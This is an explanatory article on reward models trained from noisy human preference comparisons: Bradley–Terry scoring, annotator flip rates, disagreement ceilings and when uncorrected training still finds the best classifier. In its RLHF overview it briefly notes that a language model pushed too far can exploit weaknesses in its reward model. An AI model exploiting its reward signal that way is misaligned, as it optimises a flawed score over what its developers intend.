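# Can a reward model trained only on noisy human preferences reach the lowest possible error?

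## What does a reward model learn from, and what would optimal error mean?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward, for how good the response is. Developers use reward models to train large language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to raise its scores. To produce training data for the reward model, annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then fit the reward model to many of these judgements.

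*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual pipeline. After pre-training, the language model learns to imitate responses that people wrote. Developers then train the reward model on people's comparisons of responses. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to increase its average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the model produced by the imitation step. The penalty is there because a model that moves too far can exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. Comparisons are useful because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, and because qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct answer to imitate.

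The standard way to build a reward model is to remove the final layer of a fine-tuned language model and train the rest to output a scalar, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT. Human comparisons are now one of several training signals. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes RLHF alongside rewards from automatic checking, mostly in mathematics and coding, and rewards from rubrics that a language model applies. But developers still collect human preferences. The 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks crowd workers do to help improve Anthropic's models.

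### From comparisons to a score

Liu and colleagues take their running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL answers "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and cautions that political positions change. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer, which was more accurate but also much longer, and we can't tell from a single preference label which of these properties led to the choice.

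To turn marks into scores, developers usually rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two responses, the Bradley–Terry model sets

P(A preferred) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A gap of one unit gives 0.73, and a gap of three gives 0.95. Training looks for the rewards that make the observed marks most probable, which amounts to minimising the average log-loss over all comparisons:

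loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the reward model scores A one unit higher than B, the loss is 0.31 when the annotator chose A and 1.31 when the annotator chose B. If 73% of annotators would choose A, a one-unit gap minimises the average loss on that pair. The loss is calculated the same way whether an annotator chose carefully or by mistake.

The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding five to every reward changes no probability, and the rewards have no absolute meaning. If the reward is a weighted sum of features of the text, fitting it is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training in general as logistic regression on reward differences.

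The data are much thinner than in the settings for which statisticians developed the formula. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, contrast reward modelling with a public chatbot arena, where 130 language models had met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 matches each on average. In reward modelling a given response typically enters one comparison. A mistaken mark thus has no repeat marks on the same pair to outvote it, and the model has to find the pattern across different pairs that share features. (The Bradley–Terry formula also builds in an assumption about how annotators err, which a later section examines.)

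Sun and colleagues argue that the sign of the reward gap matters more than its exact size. To pick the best of several sampled responses, a developer needs only the right order, and any order-preserving transformation of the rewards leaves the winner unchanged. They call this requirement order consistency. It turns reward modelling into binary classification. The input x is a preference pair (a prompt with two responses, A and B), and the model predicts A when r(A) − r(B) is positive and B when it is negative. Two reward models with gaps of 0.1 and 5 on the same pair make the same prediction, even though their log-losses are very different.

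The reduction discards the size of the reward gaps, which matters in the reinforcement-learning stage. There the optimiser trades reward against the drift penalty, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty. The reduction is still useful because a reward model that gets the order wrong trains the language model toward the worse response, whatever the size of the gap, and because the theory of learning from wrong labels is most developed for yes-or-no classification.

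### Clean labels, noisy labels and the flip between them

Let the clean label Y indicate whether A or B is better by the developer's chosen standard, and let the noisy label Ỹ be the annotator's label. For a pair x, the clean posterior η(x) is the probability that Y favours A, and the noisy posterior η̃(x) is the probability that Ỹ favours A.

The clean posterior η can lie between zero and one. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) allows for uncertainty in the clean labels and uses "noise" only for the uncertainty that labelling adds. For example, beginners might send 70% of requests to explain recursion, and programmers the rest. If response A suits beginners and response B suits programmers, then η = 0.7 even if no annotator makes a mistake.

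Two flip rates describe the mistakes. On pair x, ρ₊(x) is the probability that an annotator records B when the clean label is A, and ρ₋(x) is the probability that an annotator records A when the clean label is B. A noisy label favouring A can arise in two ways. Either the clean label was A, with probability η, and survived, with probability 1 − ρ₊; or the clean label was B, with probability 1 − η, and flipped, with probability ρ₋. Adding the two routes gives

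η̃ = (1 − ρ₊)η + ρ₋(1 − η).

For the recursion pair with ρ₊ = 0.2 and ρ₋ = 0.1, η̃ = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.59, so annotators still favour A, but by a smaller margin than in the clean labels. If ρ₊ rises to 0.4 and ρ₋ stays at 0.1, η̃ falls to 0.45 and the majority favours B.

The same formula can be rearranged as η̃ = ρ₋ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)η, which is a straight line in η whose slope is one minus the sum of the flip rates. If the rates add up to one, the slope is zero. For example, with ρ₊ = 0.7 and ρ₋ = 0.3, 30% of annotators favour A whatever the truth, so the labels carry no information about it. Menon and colleagues therefore assume that the two rates sum to less than one on every pair. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) makes the same assumption, and the definitions here largely follow its notation.

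### Measuring error

The 0-1 risk R(f) of a classifier f is the probability that its prediction differs from the clean label on a new pair. The Bayes classifier f* minimises this risk by picking A when η is above one half and B when it is below. The excess risk of f is R(f) − R(f*). On a single pair, choosing the less probable answer raises the probability of error by |2η − 1|, which is 0.9 when η = 0.95 and 0.1 when η = 0.55.

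If 80% of the pairs in a collection are easy (η = 0.9) and 20% are hard (η = 0.7), the Bayes classifier always picks A, and its error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.14. A reward model that picks B only on the hard pairs has an error rate of 0.22, so its excess risk is 0.22 − 0.14 = 0.08.

The Bayes classifier for the noisy labels picks A wherever η̃ exceeds one half. Suppose annotators make no mistakes on the easy pairs but have flip rates of 0.4 and 0.1 on the hard ones, so that η̃ = 0.45 there. The noisy Bayes classifier then picks B on the hard pairs, where the clean one picks A. Its error is lower than the clean classifier's on fresh annotator labels (17% versus 19%) but higher on clean labels (22% versus 14%). A developer who compared the two on held-out annotations would therefore choose the one that makes more errors on clean labels.

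Nobody can compute these risks directly, because the posteriors are unknown. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) instead selects, from a chosen class of models, the one that makes the fewest errors on the training labels. Im and Grigas write fₙ for the model that ERM selects using n clean labels and f̃ₙ for the one it selects using n noisy labels, with no correction for the noise. The error count is a function with jumps, which is hard to minimise, so practitioners substitute a smooth loss, usually the Bradley–Terry log-loss in reward modelling.

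A low training error is little evidence of a low true error if the class of models can fit any set of labels. The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of pairs that its members can label in every possible way. A class with a larger VC dimension needs more labels before the training error becomes a reliable estimate of the true error.

If ERM failed on some problem, a better method might still succeed. For a given class of problems, a minimax lower bound gives an excess risk that no method can avoid on the hardest problem in the class.

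A small example with clean labels shows how such a bound arises. Suppose that η is either 0.6 or 0.4 on a certain pair, and the learner gets one label. No strategy does better in both cases than following that label, which leads to the wrong choice with probability 0.4. A wrong choice raises the risk by 0.2, so the expected excess risk is 0.08. With 101 independent labels and a majority vote, it drops to about 0.004. The bound here shrinks towards zero as labels accumulate, but in other problems a minimax bound can stay above a fixed positive value at every sample size.

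### Kinds of noise

How much harm noise does depends on what the flip rates can vary with. Im and Grigas order the noise models in the literature from simplest to most general. The preference examples and numbers in this table are illustrative.

| Kind of noise | Flip rates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant ("random classification noise") | One number for all pairs and both labels | Annotators press the wrong key on 5% of pairs |
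| Label-dependent ("class-conditional noise") | Two numbers, ρ₊ and ρ₋, the same for all pairs | A always appears first and hurried annotators lean towards it: 5% flips when A is better, 15% when B is |
| Symmetric, varying by pair ("purely instance-dependent noise") | ρ₊(x) = ρ₋(x) on each pair | 2% flips between a correct answer and gibberish, 40% between two near-equal summaries |
| Instance- and label-dependent | ρ₊(x) and ρ₋(x) both free | Annotators lean towards length: where the lengths differ greatly, 5% flips when the longer response is better and 40% when the shorter one is |

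Instance-dependent noise and label-dependent noise both include constant noise as a special case, but neither includes the other. Instance- and label-dependent noise includes all three.

Research on preference data has moved along this scale, toward noise that depends on the example. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye et al., 2025) criticizes earlier work on robust RLHF for flipping preferences at a fixed rate, regardless of what the annotator was reading. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) similarly criticizes methods that assume class-dependent noise, because ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement than clear ones. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) includes experiments with both uniform flips and flips that become more likely as the two options get closer in strength.

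Models that go beyond a fixed error rate usually assume symmetric noise that grows with difficulty. Sun and colleagues assume that an annotator's accuracy rises with the true reward gap, starting from 50% when the responses are equally good. In their simulations, this rule produced overall error rates between 5% and 38%, a range they consider realistic for human annotators. Xu and colleagues give each pair its own flip rate ε, which makes η̃ equal to (1 − ε)η + ε(1 − η). They estimate ε from features of the pair, including length. The length feature uses the average length of the two responses and the absolute difference between their lengths, and neither changes when the responses are swapped. The model can therefore represent annotators erring more often when lengths differ, but not erring in favour of the longer response.

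Such leanings make the noise depend on the label as well as the pair. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a labeller who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong. This labeller errs often when the hesitant answer is correct and rarely when the confident one is. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer responses are over-represented among the chosen ones across preference datasets, and that annotators favour responses that match a user's existing beliefs.

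Developers commonly randomise the order in which annotators see the two responses, as OpenAI did in the final evaluations of *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). This works well against position bias. In the table's example, 5% of labels flip when the better response comes first and 15% when it comes second. If each response is equally likely to come first, the noise becomes symmetric, with an average flip rate of 10% whichever response is better.

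The coin does not cancel a bias towards length, because an annotator who favours the longer text will do so on either side of the screen. Averaging over positions therefore leaves the two flip rates as unequal as before. The reward model reads both texts, so it can also learn this bias as a pattern.

Length can strongly affect practising lawyers' choices even when the order of the options is randomised. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write legal documents at three levels of quality and asked lawyers to choose between them (a lawyer's choice matched the majority of the others 66.2% of the time). The better document was almost always longer. The researchers then regenerated the weaker document to be longer than the better one, and showed 300 such pairs, in random order, to lawyers who had judged the original versions. The better document's win rate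 fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Some of that drop may not be error, since a longer legal analysis may contain more useful material, and the researchers caution that their design does not fully separate length from substance. But the result does show that lawyers' choices can depend on something that randomising the order does not remove.

### What "optimal" has to specify

Whether a reward model can reach the lowest possible error depends first on whose labels count as correct. The target is the noisy Bayes classifier if error is measured against fresh annotator labels, and f* if it is measured against clean labels. The 2019 OpenAI paper warned that success with the same pool of labellers does not show that their evaluations capture "what we really care about". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that pooling comparisons from many people does not recover a neutral human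 preference, because the result depends on how the developer samples and aggregates them. The clean label is therefore partly the developer's choice, which might be factual correctness, the view of an expert panel after deliberation, or the considered judgement of the users themselves. The flip rates change with that choice. The theory treats the choice as fixed and measures error against it.

The choice of model class also limits how low the error can go. A reward model that assigns one number to each response cannot represent a cycle in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A linear score on a language model's frozen features can represent fewer reward functions than a network in which every layer is trained. Im and Grigas therefore compare f̃ₙ with the best model in its class, which may have higher risk than f*. Perfect labels would not close that gap, so it should not be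 attributed to label noise.

The number of comparisons also matters. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a test in which 33.6% of 300,000 labels, drawn at random from a Bradley–Terry model, differed from their noiseless versions. The scaling trend found with noiseless labels persisted, with a slightly looser fit. The accompanying theorem predicts the same trend under this kind of noise only with more comparisons, so the noise increases the amount of data needed. Real comparisons may also provide less information than the same number of independent ones, which the standard theorems assume. The InstructGPT paper found comparisons within one labelling task so correlated that a single pass over the shuffled dataset made the reward model overfit.

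Let f̃ₙ be the model that ERM selects, using n independent noisy comparisons, from a class that contains the clean Bayes classifier. The question is then whether R(f̃ₙ) falls to R(f*) as n grows without limit and, if it does not, which properties of the flip rates determine the remaining error.

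## Does annotator disagreement set the floor?

Annotators often disagree about which response is better, so even the best reward model will sometimes mispredict their labels. On a pair with noisy posterior η̃, the best prediction of the next annotator's label is the more popular response, which is wrong with probability min(η̃, 1 − η̃). The average over all pairs, E[min(η̃, 1 − η̃)], is the disagreement floor, the lowest error any model can have when scored against fresh noisy labels. The floor applies only to that kind of scoring, so it is not a general limit on how accurate a reward model can be.

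The clean-error floor is the excess risk against clean labels that remains however many noisy labels a developer collects. With enough data, a flexible model trained by ERM approaches the noisy Bayes classifier, which has excess risk only on pairs where η̃ and η lie on opposite sides of one half. Annotators' votes are enough to determine the disagreement floor, but the clean-error floor also depends on η, which can't be determined from votes alone.

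### From an agreement rate to the best accuracy

Dataset papers usually report how often two annotators agree. Suppose two annotators judge the same pair independently. They agree if both choose A or both choose B, which has probability

a(x) = η̃² + (1 − η̃)² = 1 − 2η̃(1 − η̃).

Let m(x) be the larger of η̃ and 1 − η̃, which is the best possible accuracy on the pair against one fresh label. Since m is at least one half, the difference m(x) − a(x) = (1 − m)(2m − 1) is never negative. The best average accuracy is therefore at least the average agreement a.

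For the upper limit, solving the equation for m gives m = (1 + √(2a(x) − 1))/2. This curve is concave in a(x), so for a given average agreement the best accuracy is highest when all pairs have the same agreement (Jensen's inequality). Together,

a ≤ best accuracy ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1))/2.

With a = 0.714, the best accuracy lies between 71.4% and 82.7%, and both ends are attainable. If annotators are unanimous on 42.8% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, the best accuracy is 0.428 + 0.572/2 = 71.4%. If they split 82.7 to 17.3 on every pair, two annotators also agree 71.4% of the time, but a model that always picks the more popular response is right 82.7% of the time.

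A model can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) showed this in a simulation in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Two artificial annotators labelled examples at random, with probabilities that followed a logistic curve, and a logistic regression was fitted to 1,000 of these labels. On average, the annotators scored 0.58 against each other on F1 (a measure that combines precision and recall), while the model scored 0.67 against them. The model scored higher because its predictions leave out most of the random error in each annotator's labels. It often kept this advantage when the annotators had different thresholds, but could lose it when it lacked a variable that they were using. The paper also cites an earlier review that found 20 real systems outperforming inter-annotator agreement.

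### Two published ceilings

The figure of 71.4% comes from Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. They asked 16 experts, all with at least a master's degree, to compare pairs of long research reports written by AI systems. Three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs. They then trained a model to write a scoring rubric for each query, and used another language model to score both reports against that rubric. The resulting choices matched the human label on 65.68% of the test pairs.

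The 71.4% agreement rate is the lowest the accuracy ceiling could be, although Lv and colleagues call it a "practical upper bound" for any model trained on these labels and conclude that ambiguous pairs account for most of the remaining error. Their test labels are also majority votes of three experts, which are easier to predict than single votes. If a share m of experts favours the more popular report, a majority of three favours it with probability m³ + 3m²(1 − m), so the same agreement rate allows a best accuracy anywhere from 71.4% to 92.1%. The model is between 6 and 26 points short of the ceiling, and the published figures are not enough to tell how much of that gap a better model could close.

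The share of unanimous pairs, 57.8%, does not narrow this range. With three independent votes per pair, the expected unanimity rate is (3a − 1)/2, where a is the agreement rate, so it adds no new information. Five votes per pair would provide more information.

Estimating η̃ on each pair from the observed votes is also risky. If experts are evenly split on a pair, three votes will come out 3–0 a quarter of the time and 2–1 otherwise, so the average minority share is 25%, when the true floor on that pair is 50%. For the research reports, this method would put the best accuracy against a single expert at 85.9%, above the 82.7% maximum implied by the agreement rate.

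Inoshita (2026) found in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* that the estimated disagreement floor depends heavily on the choice of estimator when data is sparsely annotated. For texts sorted into seven emotion categories, with an average of 3.41 annotators each, estimates ranged from 25.8% to 39.1%. Inoshita also treats scoring against one random annotator and scoring against a majority as separate protocols, each with its own ceiling.

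A different problem affects the ceiling that Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) propose in *TASTE*, a dataset of professional designers' preferences between AI-generated graphics. Five designers judged each pair. *TASTE* describes its "leave-one-out" ceiling of 0.741 as one designer's accuracy against the majority of the other four, but the formula divides the number of designers in the majority by five, so it includes the designer's own vote. For a 3–2 split, the formula gives 0.6. Leaving out each designer in turn gives 0.3, with half credit for ties, because the three designers in the majority each face a 2–2 tie and the two in the minority each face a 3–1 majority against them.

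The designers split 5–0 on 17.3% of pairs, 4–1 on 36.1% and 3–2 on 46.6%, so the corrected ceiling is 0.173 + 0.8 × 0.361 + 0.3 × 0.466 = 0.602. The original formula would give 0.69 even for five people tossing coins. The splits also imply that two designers agree on 57.6% of pairs, which puts the best accuracy against a new designer between 57.6% and 69.5%. The published ceiling of 0.741 is above that range. A small neural network that Zhu and colleagues trained on the data reached 0.611, which is far below the published ceiling but close to the corrected one, although the treatment of ties affects the comparison.

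They also propose a second ceiling, 0.767, for a model that is always right on 5–0 and 4–1 splits and right half the time on 3–2 splits. This is not a strict limit either. Five annotators choosing at random would still produce a 5–0 or 4–1 split 37.5% of the time, and no model could predict which option won. But a 3–2 split may come from a real lean in the population, which a model could learn.

### Where the two floors part

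Even a correct ceiling of this kind limits only how well a model can predict annotators' choices. It can be far from the limit on clean accuracy, as an invented population with three groups of comparisons shows. In group 1, one response is clearly better, and 20% of annotators pick the wrong one. In group 2, the two responses are nearly tied, and annotators pick the worse one 45% of the time, whichever response is better. In group 3, a short correct answer is paired with a long wrong one, and 70% of annotators choose the long one.

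| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs | 80% | 15% | 5% | 100% |
| Clean posterior η | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | |
| Noisy posterior η̃ | 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.3 | |
| Two annotators disagree | 32% | 50% | 42% | 35% |
| Noisy Bayes classifier, accuracy on noisy labels | 80% | 54% | 70% | 75.6% |
| Noisy Bayes classifier, accuracy on clean labels | 100% | 90% | 0% | 93.5% |
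| Clean Bayes classifier, accuracy on clean labels | 100% | 90% | 100% | 98.5% |

The disagreement floor is 24.4%, since no model can match more than 75.6% of fresh annotator labels. The clean-error floor is 98.5 − 93.5 = 5 percentage points, and all of it comes from group 3. Annotators mislabel about 26% of the pairs overall, but most of those errors are in groups 1 and 2, where the majority is right and enough data will average the errors out.

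Annotators disagree most about the near-ties in group 2, not the pairs in group 3, the harmful group. A developer who discarded the most contested 15% of pairs would therefore remove the near-ties and keep every pair in group 3. Held-out accuracy is also misleading, as it was in the earlier example of easy and hard pairs. The clean Bayes classifier matches only 73.6% of noisy labels, two percentage points fewer than the noisy Bayes classifier.

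The reason is a symmetry in the formula. The disagreement rate 2η̃(1 − η̃) has the same value at η̃ = 0.3 and at η̃ = 0.7. If 70% of annotators had favoured the correct answer in group 3, every disagreement rate in the table would be the same, as would the disagreement floor, and the clean-error floor would be zero. (Relative signal strength, which a later section takes up, uses the clean posterior to distinguish the two cases.)

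Aggregating votes does not remove the problem. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves, under its assumptions, that accuracy against aggregated human labels is a lower bound on accuracy against the truth. Those assumptions cannot hold in this population, because with a very large panel the noisy Bayes classifier would match the majority label on every pair but only 93.5% of clean labels.

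### What the published figures measure

Agreement varies considerably with the task. The next table converts published figures into a range for the best accuracy. Lv and colleagues report agreement by topic as a kappa, which is zero at chance level and one when annotators agree perfectly. With two equally common labels, the agreement rate is (1 + κ)/2. Zhu and colleagues report rank correlations between designers, which convert in the same way. The table also includes *TaP* (2025), which generates preference data automatically and compares human with machine annotations.

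| Judgements | Two people agree | Best accuracy against one fresh label |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data in *TaP* | about 80% | 80–89% |
| Research reports, all topics (Lv and colleagues) | 71.4% | 71–83% |
| Research reports on law and regulation | 75% | 75–85% |
| Research reports on the arts | 67% | 67–79% |
| Graphic design, all criteria (Zhu and colleagues) | 57.6% | 58–70% |
| Design: is the requested text rendered correctly? | 61% | 61–74% |
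| Design: colour harmony | 55% | 55–66% |

People agree more when they can check something, such as a legal rule or a spelling. Agreement also depends on which pairs they compare, not only on the topic. Lv and colleagues kept only the two best reports for each query, because their model would have learned little from an obviously weak one. Their experts would probably have agreed more often if the weak reports had been kept.

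The number of answer options also affects agreement rates. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence, three annotators chose among four options and all agreed on 39.18% of comparisons. This is lower than the 57.8% for research reports, but three annotators guessing at random would all agree only 6.25% of the time with four options, compared with 25% with two options. Two *SocialArena* annotators agree on about 57% of comparisons.

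When each pair has only one vote, a good model's error rate still gives an upper limit on the disagreement floor. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), a language model acting as judge matched 68.12% of human votes on 155,577 pairs from Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. The floor on those pairs is therefore at most about 32%. *DualEval* (2026) reports that a proprietary reward model predicted the human winner on 87.5% of 120 mathematics pairs and 73.9% of 195 coding pairs. If each human label was a single vote, the floor for the mathematics pairs is at most about 12.5%, with a sampling error of around three points. A public reward model got only 70.8% of the same mathematics pairs right, so a developer who attributed all its errors to label noise would have put the floor at about 29%, more than twice that limit.

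Published "noise rates" often come from comparing one set of labels with another. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) write that 20–40% of the preference pairs used in alignment are noisy, meaning that they contradict the ground truth. That range comes from a table of mismatches between different sources of labels, including crowd workers, AI labellers and reward models, so the reference labels may be wrong too. If both sources made independent errors at the same rate, mismatches of 20–40% would imply that each was wrong on only 11–28% of pairs. If they tended to make the same errors, the true rate could be much higher.

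*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* applies Cleanlab, a program for finding mislabelled data, to five preference datasets. Cleanlab flagged 38.97% of samples in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, and 47.77% in SHP, which also has human annotations. The shares were far lower in UltraFeedback (6.09%), HelpSteer (3.58%) and PKU-SafeRLHF (1.44%).

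Cleanlab flags labels to which a model assigns a low probability, without checking them against a second annotator or a verified answer. The result therefore depends on the model and on what counts as a sample. The HH-RLHF count of 321,600 samples is almost exactly double the 161,000 training comparisons that Gao and colleagues list for Anthropic's data, and the paper's reward models score one response at a time. Each comparison therefore probably entered twice, once as a chosen response and once as a rejected one. If so, a good response that lost to a better one would look mislabelled even if the annotator had chosen correctly.

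Another reason not to read the 39% as a rate of random error is that AI labellers match human choices on roughly 70% of the Anthropic comparisons, according to the table that Gao and colleagues compiled. If annotators had marked the wrong response on a random 39% of comparisons, no model could match more than 61% of their labels.

A low figure doesn't prove that the labels are clean either, because the model can learn a bias that most annotators share. In group 3 above, a well-fitted model would predict the long, wrong answer, and the labels furthest from its prediction would be the 30% that are correct.

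Comparison with an independent standard is more informative. The developers of *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, relabelled a human-verified dataset by several methods. Language models guided by human annotations and relevant examples matched the verified labels on 93% of one group of tasks and 84% of another. People working without a language model to check facts did worse than people and models together, especially on objective tasks. This suggests that some annotator errors come from missing knowledge, which several annotators may lack at once. (Whether annotators' errors lean in a common direction is the subject of a later section.)

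Robotics is a rare field where a programmed reward can serve as the clean label. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human preferences contradicted the reward on 60% of pairs in one robotics dataset and 55% in another. Sampling error aside, an average flip rate above 50% implies that annotators are more likely to choose the wrong option than the right one on at least some pairs, though a rate below 50% would not rule this out. The annotators may also have been judging something that the programmed reward did not measure.

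### When disagreement does set a limit, and when agreement hides one

Disagreement does produce a floor if any one of the annotators could turn out to be right. In *Structured Credal Learning*, Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2026) study a learner that trains on labels from one plausible labelling rule and may then be tested on another. They prove that no method can guarantee an excess error below half the largest disagreement rate between two annotators. If two annotators with fixed rules disagree on 30% of pairs, the floor is 15 percentage points. On those pairs, any answer that matches one annotator's rule is wrong under the other's, and the learner can't know which rule the test will use.

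The result depends on leaving the definition of the clean label open. In group 1, each pair has one true label and two annotators each make independent mistakes on 20% of pairs, so they disagree on 32% of pairs even though the clean-error floor is zero. If a developer defines the clean label in advance, for example as the view of most users, the worst-case bound applies only to the extent that the choice of standard is still in doubt.

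With a fixed standard, annotator disagreement neither implies nor rules out a floor on clean error. If annotators split 51 to 49 in favour of the better response on every pair, two annotators chosen at random disagree almost half the time. The noisy Bayes classifier still picks the better response on every pair, and the developer can learn it with a great many labels.

Suppose every annotator in group 3 chooses the long wrong answer. Disagreement in that group drops from 42% to zero and the disagreement floor drops from 24.4% to 22.9%, but the clean-error floor stays at 5 points. If annotators were unanimous and wrong on every pair, a model could predict all of their labels and never pick the better response. This matters especially for machine annotation. In *TaP*, language models agreed with one another on more than 90% of pairs, compared with about 80% for people, and any mistakes the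 models share would raise their agreement rate.

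## When does ignoring the noise still give the right answer?

Plain empirical risk minimization (ERM) can find the clean Bayes classifier even when annotators get almost half of their labels wrong. Whether it succeeds depends on how the flip rates vary with the response pair and with which response is better.

### Constant flip rates

In the simplest case, every label flips with the same probability ρ, which is below one half. Let R̃(f) be a classifier's noisy risk, the probability that its prediction differs from a fresh noisy label. This happens if the prediction is wrong and the label does not flip, or if the prediction is right and the label flips. Hence

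R̃(f) = (1 − ρ)R(f) + ρ(1 − R(f)) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)R(f),

R̃(f) − R̃(f*) = (1 − 2ρ)(R(f) − R(f*)).

The noisy excess risk is therefore the clean excess risk times 1 − 2ρ. With a flip rate of ρ = 0.2, two models with clean error rates of 5% and 10% have error rates of 23% and 26% on noisy labels. The gap narrows from five points to three, but the better model still has the lower error. Since this holds for any two models, ERM with enough data picks the best model in the class it searches. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018) add in *Classification with imperfect training labels* that a developer can tune a model's settings on noisy held-out labels without correcting for the noise. That no longer follows when the flip rates vary.

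Reward models also have some built-in protection against asymmetric noise. Swapping the two responses changes the sign of both the score r(A) − r(B) and the label, so a comparison has the same loss in either order. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use this to show that two constant flip rates, one for each position, act like a single average rate. In their example, A is better 80% of the time, and labels never flip when A is better but flip half the time when B is better. The equivalent constant rate is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%.

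Like randomising the order, this does not remove a bias that depends on the text itself. Nishimori and colleagues' motivating example is an annotator who favours GPT-4's responses over GPT-3's regardless of quality. A reward model that can recognise GPT-4's style in either position can learn that bias.

### Flip rates that vary from pair to pair

Menon and colleagues extend the result to symmetric noise whose rate ρ(x) differs between pairs. The noisy posterior is then η̃ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)η, and subtracting one half from both sides gives

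η̃(x) − ½ = (1 − 2ρ(x))(η(x) − ½).

If ρ(x) is below one half, the factor is positive and the two posteriors lie on the same side of one half, so the clean and noisy Bayes classifiers are the same (Corollary 3 in the paper).

Proposition 2 relates the risks of any classifier f:

R(f) = E[w(x) · P(f(x) ≠ Ỹ | x)] − constant, where w(x) = 1/(1 − 2ρ(x)).

The clean risk is thus a weighted version of the noisy risk, with more weight on the noisier pairs. ERM weights all pairs equally, but a pair's weight does not change which answer is best for that pair. A model that can choose separately on every pair therefore makes the same choices under either weighting.

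Proposition 4 gives the price of the noise. If no flip rate exceeds ρ_max, then

clean excess risk ≤ noisy excess risk / (1 − 2ρ_max).

The table shows this drawback at three flip rates. The last column gives the number of independent votes needed for the majority to be right about 95% of the time, assuming one response is certainly better.

| Largest flip rate | Clean excess risk allowed by one point of noisy excess risk | Votes for a 95% reliable majority |
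|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.25 points | 3 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 points | 15 |
| 0.45 | 10 points | about 270 |

A reward model usually has one vote per pair, so it must draw this evidence from similar pairs. If the noisy excess risk shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the same guarantee on clean labels requires about 1.6, 6.3 and 100 times as many comparisons as noiseless labels would.

The bound is loose when only a few pairs are very noisy. Suppose that 1% of pairs have a flip rate of 0.45, the rest have 0.1, and the noisy excess risk is one percentage point. The bound allows ten points of clean excess risk. But the very noisy pairs make up only 1% of the data, so they can add at most one point, and the total can't exceed about 2.1 points. Menon and colleagues also prove a version of the bound that depends partly on the average weight w(x), which is less sensitive to a few extreme pairs.

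Researchers tested how much label noise reduces accuracy when the amount of data is fixed. They trained models to tell handwritten sixes from sevens, flipping training labels more often for digits near the boundary between the two. A least-squares model classified 98.7% of clean test digits correctly when 16% of training labels were wrong, 94.5% at 30% and 68.7% at 45%. Isotron, an algorithm that learns both a linear score and the curve that turns scores into probabilities, classified 80.9% correctly at 45%. This kind of noise is harmless with unlimited data, but it can greatly reduce the accuracy of a model trained on a few thousand examples.

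Any training method that drives the noisy excess risk to zero also drives the clean excess risk to zero. One such method is minimising a suitable smooth loss, such as the Bradley–Terry log-loss, over a rich enough class of models.

With a restricted class, ERM can pick the worse rule even if the noise is symmetric on every pair. Suppose the class contains only two rules, "pick the longer response" and "pick the shorter response". The shorter response is better on 60% of pairs, where the flip rate is 0.4, and the longer one is better on the other 40%, where the flip rate is 0.05. On clean labels, the "shorter" rule has the lower error rate (40% against 60%). But on noisy labels its error rate is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 62%, and the "longer" rule's is 38%. ERM therefore picks the "longer" rule, because labels are more reliable on the pairs where the longer response is better, although there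 are fewer of those pairs.

An earlier theorem by Aritra Ghosh and co-workers, which Menon and colleagues restate, shows that the model with the lowest noisy risk in a class has a clean error rate of at most the best rate in the class divided by 1 − 2ρ_max, where ρ_max is the highest flip rate. If some model in the class makes no clean errors, ERM with enough data finds one that makes none. If the best model has a 2% error rate and no flip rate exceeds 0.3, the limit is 5%. For the two-rule class the limit is 200%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

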